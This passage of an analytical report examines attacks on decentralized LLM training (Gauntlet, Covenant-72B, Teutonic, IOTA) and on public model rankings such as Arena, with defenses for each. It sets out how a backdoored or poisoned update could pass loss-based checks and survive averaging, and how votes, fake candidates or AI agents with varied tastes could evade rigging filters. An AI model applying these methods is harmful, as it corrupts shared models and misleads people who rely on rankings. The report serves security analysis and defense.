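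Even so, the same participant's score can change greatly from one round to the next. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank participants tested in the same round. It then adjusts each participant's long-term rating with OpenSkill, a system similar to those used to rate chess players. In a simulation, a participant that processed 800,000 tokens per round soon had a higher rating than one that processed 400,000, and the rating of a participant that fell three rounds behind dropped quickly.

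### Catching copied work

Participants publish their updates for everyone to download, so a lazy participant could submit a copy of someone else's update and get a good loss score. One party could also register twice and upload the same update under both names.

To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text in every round. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on other text, so the validator measures the loss score on both and updates a running average:

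new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text).

Here γ sets how much of the old average remains, and the sign is +1 or −1. If a participant's updates do better on its assigned text in 90% of tests, its μ approaches 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copied update was trained on another participant's text, so it does better on the copier's assigned text only about half the time, and the copier's μ approaches 0. If someone submits the same update under two identities, it can pass the test for one, but it has no advantage on the text assigned to the other, whose μ also approaches 0.

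Gauntlet multiplies μ by the participant's long-term rating to get their overall score, so a copier scores close to zero however good the copied update is.

Cheaper checks cover more participants, and always include those whose updates currently count. A participant fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is out of date. To check the copy, the validator compares a few of its parameters with its own:

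sync score = (average absolute difference) / (learning rate).

In the first Gauntlet run, every parameter moved up or down by exactly one learning rate per round, so this score roughly measures how many rounds a participant is behind. A score above 3 counts as a failure and multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce μ to 24% of its former value. These checks are better at catching faults than deception, because a dishonest participant can copy the expected parameters from the public model.

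### Pay and influence follow different rules

Gauntlet pays each participant the following share of the rewards:

share = (score − lowest score)² / (sum of this square over all participants).

Lidin and colleagues square each identity's margin above the lowest score to encourage a user with ten graphics processors to combine them behind one identity. Suppose one processor scores 1 point above the lowest score, ten working together score 10 points above it, and everyone else's squares add up to 100. The ten processors get 100/200, or 50%, of the rewards as one identity, but a total of 10/110, or about 9%, as ten identities.

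The real advantage may be smaller. Ratings depend on how often an update beats the others, not by how much, so combining ten processors may not raise the score tenfold. Combining them earns more than running them separately only if it multiplies the score by more than √10, or about 3.2.

An operator might also benefit from both by using all ten processors to train one update on the text assigned to ten identities, then submitting a slightly different version under each name. If every version scored 10 points, the operator would get 1,000/1,100, or 91% of the rewards. The test on assigned text would be less reliable here because each identity's text would be only a tenth of what the update had trained on.

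Squaring the scores affects participants' pay but not their influence over the model. In its first run, Gauntlet averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants with equal weight. An attacker with one identity in the top 15 would therefore supply one-fifteenth of the average, and an attacker with ten would supply two-thirds.

Gauntlet scales the selected updates to the same length before averaging them. This matters because the loss score can't detect an oversized update. The validator keeps only the sign of each entry when it tests an update, so multiplying the update by 1,000 doesn't change its score.

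### Two open runs

The first run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. The model's accuracy on three benchmarks was within half a percentage point of that of a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. The comparison is loose because participants could process as much text as they liked, and the total was between 100 billion and 200 billion tokens. During the first half of training, the loss fell faster than in the conventional run, which suggests the rewards encouraged participants to do more than the minimum.

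Covenant-72B was 60 times larger and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. A round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. Communication was that short because participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146. The table compares the model's accuracy, in percent, with that of two models trained in data centers.

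| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag (completing passages) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

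Covenant-72B is therefore about as good as older models of its size. Its lead on MMLU came from the last 90 of 6,190 rounds, when participants switched to higher-quality text and the score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%.

In the Covenant-72B report, Lidin and colleagues count an average of 24.4 active participants per round, of whom Gauntlet selected 16.9. At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. The report calls this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity can change hands. But one party can also hold several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 independent contributors.

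### What participants tried

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet that hosted both runs, describes several attempts to cheat. Some participants copied others' uploads. Others did good work until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and relied on that score. One Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole subnet by sending updates with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it.

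The guide also claims that AI training can tolerate only about 5% to 7.5% of participants misbehaving, but it doesn't explain where the figure comes from. In a round with 15 updates, that would be about one update.

Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, drew the lesson "Don't fight your miners" from the early runs, according to TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*. His team came to rely on rewards that made useful work the most profitable choice. But rewards can have loopholes. After Covenant-72B, the team ran a contest called Crusades for the most efficient training code, and participants "broke it" within a day, as TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports. The relaunched contest paid only the top entrant, at about 5% of the contributors' usual rewards. The subnet destroyed the rest, and would destroy all of the rewards if it detected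 cheating, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*.

These were mostly attempts to make money. Gauntlet deals with them reasonably well because a participant who wants to be paid every day has to keep passing its tests.

### What Gauntlet can miss

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behavior entirely, and that a participant may get a bad update into the model before their score falls.

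The second risk comes partly from the small number of tests. In the first run, validators could test five participants per round. If they chose five of 25 at random, a participant would wait five rounds on average for a test and have an 11% chance of going ten rounds without one. An attacker could build up a good rating, then switch to harmful updates and stay in the top 15 until its next test. Scaling limits these updates only as much as norm clipping would, and Gauntlet averages the selected updates instead of using a median or another robust rule.

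Getting selected may not be difficult either. Covenant-72B allowed up to 20 updates per round but used only 16.9 on average, so there was often room for any update that passed the checks. The main obstacle was the cost of hardware. Nine identities would have been enough for a majority in an average round. At the $50 an hour that Cruz gives for a suitable machine, they would have cost $10,800 a day, and the final 90 rounds took only about 32 hours.

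Gauntlet also depends heavily on one validator. Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores to determine pay, but in the 2025 implementation, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of selected participants and could have put its own identities on it. That validator also told new and restarting participants where to download the current model, so it could have given them an altered one. Lidin and colleagues say that future versions could decentralize both tasks.

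### Would a loss score notice a backdoor?

A loss score probably wouldn't reveal a well-designed backdoor, because the validator's sample of ordinary text is unlikely to contain the trigger. The backdoored update would score slightly worse only because the attacker had put some effort into the hidden behavior rather than lowering the loss.

An attacker might need to add little data to poison the model. Each Covenant-72B participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and the 250 documents that were enough to poison models in Souly and colleagues' experiments would equal 3.6% of that. An attacker could train normally on its assigned text and add the poisoned documents. The update would still lower the loss, pass the assigned-text check and have a normal length. Gauntlet also allows participants to use extra data because it rewards those who find better ways to train.

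Whether the backdoor would survive averaging is much less certain. Souly and colleagues spread their poisoned documents throughout centralized training, while this attacker would supply about one-seventeenth of the averaged update. In Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, poisoned data held by one participant in ten had almost no effect. But the attacker could repeat the attack over many rounds or use more identities.

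Compression might also help the attacker. Covenant-72B participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries in an update, normally the largest ones. An attacker could instead send entries that honest participants rarely send, much as the Neurotoxin attack does, so later updates would be less likely to undo the change.

Covenant-72B's benchmark results show that nobody ruined the model, which is some evidence against severe untargeted poisoning. But a backdoored model would score equally well, and good results are little evidence of resistance to attack unless we know that a competent attacker tried. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many of the rejected updates were malicious and how many were just faulty or weak. The simulations in the 2025 paper didn't include a deliberate attacker.

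### What happened after Covenant-72B

Gauntlet's run on Bittensor ended soon after Covenant-72B, when Covenant AI left the network in its dispute with Jacob Steeves. Dare claimed that Steeves controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades. According to The Block, Steeves said that Covenant AI's subnets had not been running but did not respond to Dare's claim. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that Dare sold about $10 million of subnet tokens within hours of announcing the exit, and many in the community saw the departure as a way to cash out. Whoever is right, people who control a network's software or hold many of its tokens can affect a training run without sending bad updates.

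Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, replaced the system four days later with Teutonic, the contest between whole models described earlier. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, he called the old mechanism "limited" because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. Teutonic accepts models trained on any hardware by any method. Validators test each one on 10,000 text samples, and the contributor of the best model receives all the rewards.

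This removes the reason to copy an update, since a copy can't beat the original. But it makes backdoors more dangerous. Under Gauntlet, other participants' updates dilute an attacker's update. In Teutonic, the winning model replaces the previous one, so an attacker would need to win only once, with a backdoored model that had a lower loss on ordinary text. If later challengers started from that model, they might inherit the backdoor.

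### Paying for work instead of results

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Macrocosmos that pays contributors for the amount of work they do. The system uses pipeline parallelism, so a validator can't easily measure how much one participant's work improves the whole model.

Instead, validators secretly follow randomly assigned participants and repeat part of their work. If the results are similar enough, a participant earns one point for each backward pass it completed. The points count toward its pay for a fixed period and then expire, so it can't keep earning from old work. Because points are proportional to work, participants have no reason to split or merge identities, whereas Gauntlet's squared scores reward merging.

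Participants can't experiment with better training methods, because the validator would get a different result, but the same strictness makes it harder to add poisoned data or change a layer. Participants don't know when a validator is following them. If validators follow 10% of participants in each period, someone who always cheats detectably has a 65% chance of being caught within ten periods.

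A backdoor added gradually might still pass. The validator measures whether two sets of activations point in nearly the same direction, which allows small changes. It also copies the participant's layers before repeating the work, so any harmful change already in those layers will appear in its own results. IOTA also lets outsiders read the training text at the first stage and compute the loss at the last, whereas Pluralis-8B kept them in the middle of the pipeline.

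IOTA checks the averaging of layers separately. It divides the parameters into slices and assigns each slice to a different pair of participants, who should get the same average. A participant who cheats will disagree with every honest partner. Two colluders can falsify only the slice they share without causing a disagreement. With 50 participants there are 1,225 pairs, so ten colluders can falsify 45 slices, or 3.7% of the parameters, and 25 can falsify about 24%.

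Quinque and colleagues also propose a loss-based test called CLASP, which they left out of the first release. It sends each piece of text along a random path through the pipeline and looks for participants whose paths have unusually high losses. In a simulation with five participants at each of five stages, the malicious ones stood out clearly, but the simulation assumed that each one raised the loss by 10%. CLASP also assumes that participants at different stages don't collude. Like Gauntlet's score, it would miss a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

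## Can a coordinated group corrupt public model rankings?

Operators of an open training run can test an update on trusted text, but a public ranking has no equivalent test for votes, because each vote records a personal preference. In simulations, a few hundred well-targeted votes are often enough to move a model up one place. It is less clear whether anyone has done this on a live site.

### How votes become a ranking

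The best-known public ranking is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Researchers call each comparison a battle.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R such that

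chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each win half of their battles, and a model that leads by 100 points wins 64%. The Elo system used in chess has the same formula but adjusts ratings after each game:

new R_A = R_A + μ × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and μ sets the size of the adjustment. Bradley-Terry instead considers all the votes together and finds the ratings that make them most likely, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

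Suppose models A and B have each been in 10,000 battles against average opponents. A won 50% and B won 51%, so B leads by about 7 points. If attackers vote for A every time it appears, A needs 205 extra wins to overtake B. On a site with 200 models that picks pairs evenly, A appears in only 1% of battles, so the attackers would have to start about 20,500 battles. They could halve that number by also voting against B whenever it appears.

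### Recognizing a hidden model

Arena hides the models' names to prevent this kind of voting, but models have recognizable styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words they used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers could tell a target model's answers from other models' with over 95% accuracy. Asking "Who are you?" also identified the model more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes if an answer names the model.

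That accuracy is less impressive when the target is rare. With 129 models, the target appears in about 16 of every 1,000 battles. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would spot about 15 of these but also raise about 49 false alarms in the other 984. Each false alarm leads the attacker to vote for the wrong model.

Some attacks require recognizing every model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to distinguish 25 models. It identified the correct model 79% of the time for prompts it had not seen in training. It also identified the model behind 91% of 360 answers that three models gave on the real site.

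If a model's weights are public, attackers can run it themselves and calculate how likely it was to write a given answer. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports identifying such models with over 80% precision using this method. For models with private weights, the paper's method compares the answer with a sample from each candidate, and it was right only about 40% to 50% of the time.

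### How many votes does it take?

Huang and colleagues simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. Their attackers voted only when they recognized the target.

| Change in rank | Votes | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

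Low-ranked models are easier to move because they have fewer votes. The number of battles measures an attack's size better than the vote counts, which are only about 1.6% of the battles and so appear to leave out false alarms.

Min and colleagues found a way to use the other battles too. Ratings are relative, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose A has fought only C, and they are even. B has fought only D and won 510 of 1,000 battles. C and D have split their 1,000 battles against each other evenly. B therefore leads A by 7 points. If attackers add 21 votes for C against D, C's rating rises above D's by slightly more than 7 points. A is still level with C, so A overtakes B, although neither A nor B was in those 21 battles.

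In simulations with 20,000 added votes and visible model names, this method raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when attackers voted only on the target. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the attackers' battles. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. Min and colleagues say in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but they used 20,000 in most of their main experiments.

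A more realistic simulation used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and the imperfect classifier. The target model rose five places on average when the attackers had the full voting records, and three when they had only the public ratings.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a simpler strategy in 2026, using a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Their attacker votes for the target model when it appears and otherwise for the worse answer, which pulls down the strong models ranked above the target. With up to 10,000 added votes, this strategy raised some models by as many as 15 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

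The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same small gains could take up to about 100,000 votes there. Its rankings for specialized tasks such as coding have far fewer votes, so they are easier to manipulate.

Some studies report far smaller numbers. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed which model ranked first in a dataset of 57,477 votes by adding nine votes or reversing three. The Decoder reports on another study in which removing 0.003% of the votes was enough. These results mainly show that the top two models were nearly tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required a lead too large to be due to chance, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. An outsider also can't reverse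 other people's votes or choose which models to compare.

Arena now shows near ties by publishing the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in all the ratings. This makes a one-place change less meaningful. But the ranges account only for random variation in the votes, so they don't protect against a large number of false votes.

### Attacks that need no false votes

Attackers can also choose prompts that suit their model and then vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 battles in whichever language favored the target. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place with Hungarian prompts, and another from 38th to 23rd with Croatian. The attackers don't need to recognize any model. Because each vote reflects a real preference, a test for dishonest voting would probably miss them.

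The size of these gains is uncertain because the simulation copied existing battles, and a language needed only 20 of them to qualify. A model could look strong in so few battles by luck, and new battles might not produce the same result. Still, dividing the prompts by broader traits, such as math or creativity, produced gains of up to 14 places.

Attackers can also add fake candidates instead of fake voters. Suppose model B beats model A 70% of the time, and a weak model, C, loses to A 80% of the time but to B only 60%. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks models by their average win rate, so B leads with 65% to A's 55%. Adding two copies of C raises A's average to 67.5% and lowers B's to 62.5%, which puts A in the lead even though it usually loses to B.

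This attack raised one target from 19th to 4th place using ten copies of the most useful model, although most gains were between one and seven places. Combining copies with chosen prompts moved one model up 45 places. The obvious defense is to limit how many similar models anyone can submit.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested a formula that gives wins by low-ranked models less weight. It resembles Nauru's voting system, where manipulation seems less effective than under Kiribati's simpler system. With the formula, the largest gain from copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

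Companies can distort a ranking without fake voters or copies by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena had let a few companies do this, with Meta, Google and Amazon among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena replied that the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it faded as new votes came in. The smaller figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, the best of ten identical versions would score about 10 points too high by chance, so most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between versions.

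Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, lets all companies test several private versions of a model. If a company then releases a tested version, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

### What do defenses cost an attacker?

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = accounts × price per account + battles × price per battle + cost of the classifier.

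Without defenses, an attacker needs only one account and battles are almost free, so the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. Login requirements raise the price of an account, and rate limits increase the number of accounts needed. If an attacker needs 45,000 battles to move from second to first place and each account can start only 100, the attack requires 450 accounts. These would cost $450 at $1 each, or $22,500 at the $50 assumed earlier for a rented, verified identity.

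A stricter rate limit would cost attackers more but also exclude more honest votes. Huang and colleagues suggest starting at the median number of battles per user, which would restrict up to half of honest users.

The site can also raise an attacker's costs by requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated voting, or by refusing prompts that someone has already used. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a classifier for each new prompt would cost about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had never seen, so an attacker may not have to pay this. A model's owner could avoid the cost by adding a hidden watermark to the model's answers or by keeping a record of everything the model writes.

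Statistical tests look for voters with unusual preferences. One test calculates how likely a person's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user, and flags the person if their votes are less likely than those of about 99% of simulated ordinary users. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, this test caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target model, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those battles easily passed.

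The site could detect these attackers by adding a little noise to the ratings it publishes, because anyone who followed the noisy ratings too closely would stand out. More noise made attackers easier to detect but made the published ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tested three defenses against their own attacks:

- Suspending users who repeatedly cast the same kind of vote removed 80% of the gain for attackers who abstained whenever the target was absent. Attackers can avoid this by varying their votes.
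- The statistical test caught one version of the attack that uses every battle. When the attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
- Discarding votes for models with less than a 30% chance of winning still left the attackers with a gain of six or seven places. This filter would also discard honest votes for a weak model that had written an unusually good answer.

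TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech programs, restricts both voters and prompts. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, people must sign in with an account that is at least 30 days old, and they can't skip a comparison. A vote changes the public ratings only if the text came unaltered from the site's collection, so attackers can't influence the ratings by writing prompts that favor or identify a model. They could still learn to recognize a model's voice, and they could meet the age requirement by creating accounts a month in advance.

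### Limiting each voter's influence

Bradley-Terry gives every vote the same weight, so a person who votes 1,000 times can have far more influence than someone who votes once. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) instead proposes limiting each person's influence. It calls a voting rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing everything one voter submitted changes each result by at most L.

An ordinary median does not guarantee this, because attackers only have to outnumber the honest people who rated a particular item, and there may be just three of them. A modified median has the required property. It chooses the score y that minimizes

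y²/(2L) + |y − x_1| + … + |y − x_n|,

where x_i is voter i's score for the item. The first term pulls the result toward zero, and each voter can move it by at most L.

Suppose L is 0.1 and three honest people each give an item a score of 1. The result is 0.3. One attacker who votes −1 lowers it to 0.2, and voting −1,000 would have the same effect. The drawback is that a good item with few ratings gets a low score. In this example, the item needs ten honest voters to reach 1. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos, uses this approach.

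Ten attackers, or one attacker with ten accounts, could lower the score from 0.3 to −0.7. Limiting each account's influence therefore still requires limiting how many accounts one person can have, such as through the personhood checks described earlier. Weighting votes by stake, as Bittensor does, would instead give the most influence to the richest voters, who might include the companies being ranked.

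The operators of a ranking like Arena's would also need to know which votes came from the same person. People may behave differently if they have to log in, and Huang and colleagues warn that this could change what the ranking measures.

### Has anyone rigged a live ranking?

The simulations used real past votes, but the attackers' votes never reached the live rankings. Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the platform in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. The site already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding login and another bot test. The developers wrote in a note in the paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

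This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because attackers who mostly follow the public ranking look like ordinary voters. Outsiders can't easily check either. Arena's policy invites anyone to audit the ranking with its published data, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data it used do not identify voters. Someone studying those data could not tell whether 1,000 votes came from 1,000 people or from one. Publishing a random code in place of each voter's name would make such checks possible, but would also make it easier to work out who some voters are.

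The policy explains how Arena samples models and lists new ones, but not whether voters must log in or how it filters suspicious votes. Keeping some details secret makes the filters harder to evade, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from measuring how well they work.

People who bet on the ranking, like AI companies, have a reason to cheat. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed one with $77,500 in trades on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's ranking with a score of at least 1530. A bettor may need to move a score by only a few points on one particular day. One anonymous forum user claimed to have made thousands of dollars by rigging votes on models they had bet on. The platform's developers responded that their defenses filter out such votes.

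AI agents could make these attacks cheaper. An agent can write a new prompt for every battle, compare the answers and vote with plausible but varied tastes, which would weaken defenses that look for repeated prompts or unusual voting. If each battle cost one cent, 45,000 battles would cost $450, excluding the cost of the accounts. No one appears to have published an estimate of how many votes on public rankings already come from agents.
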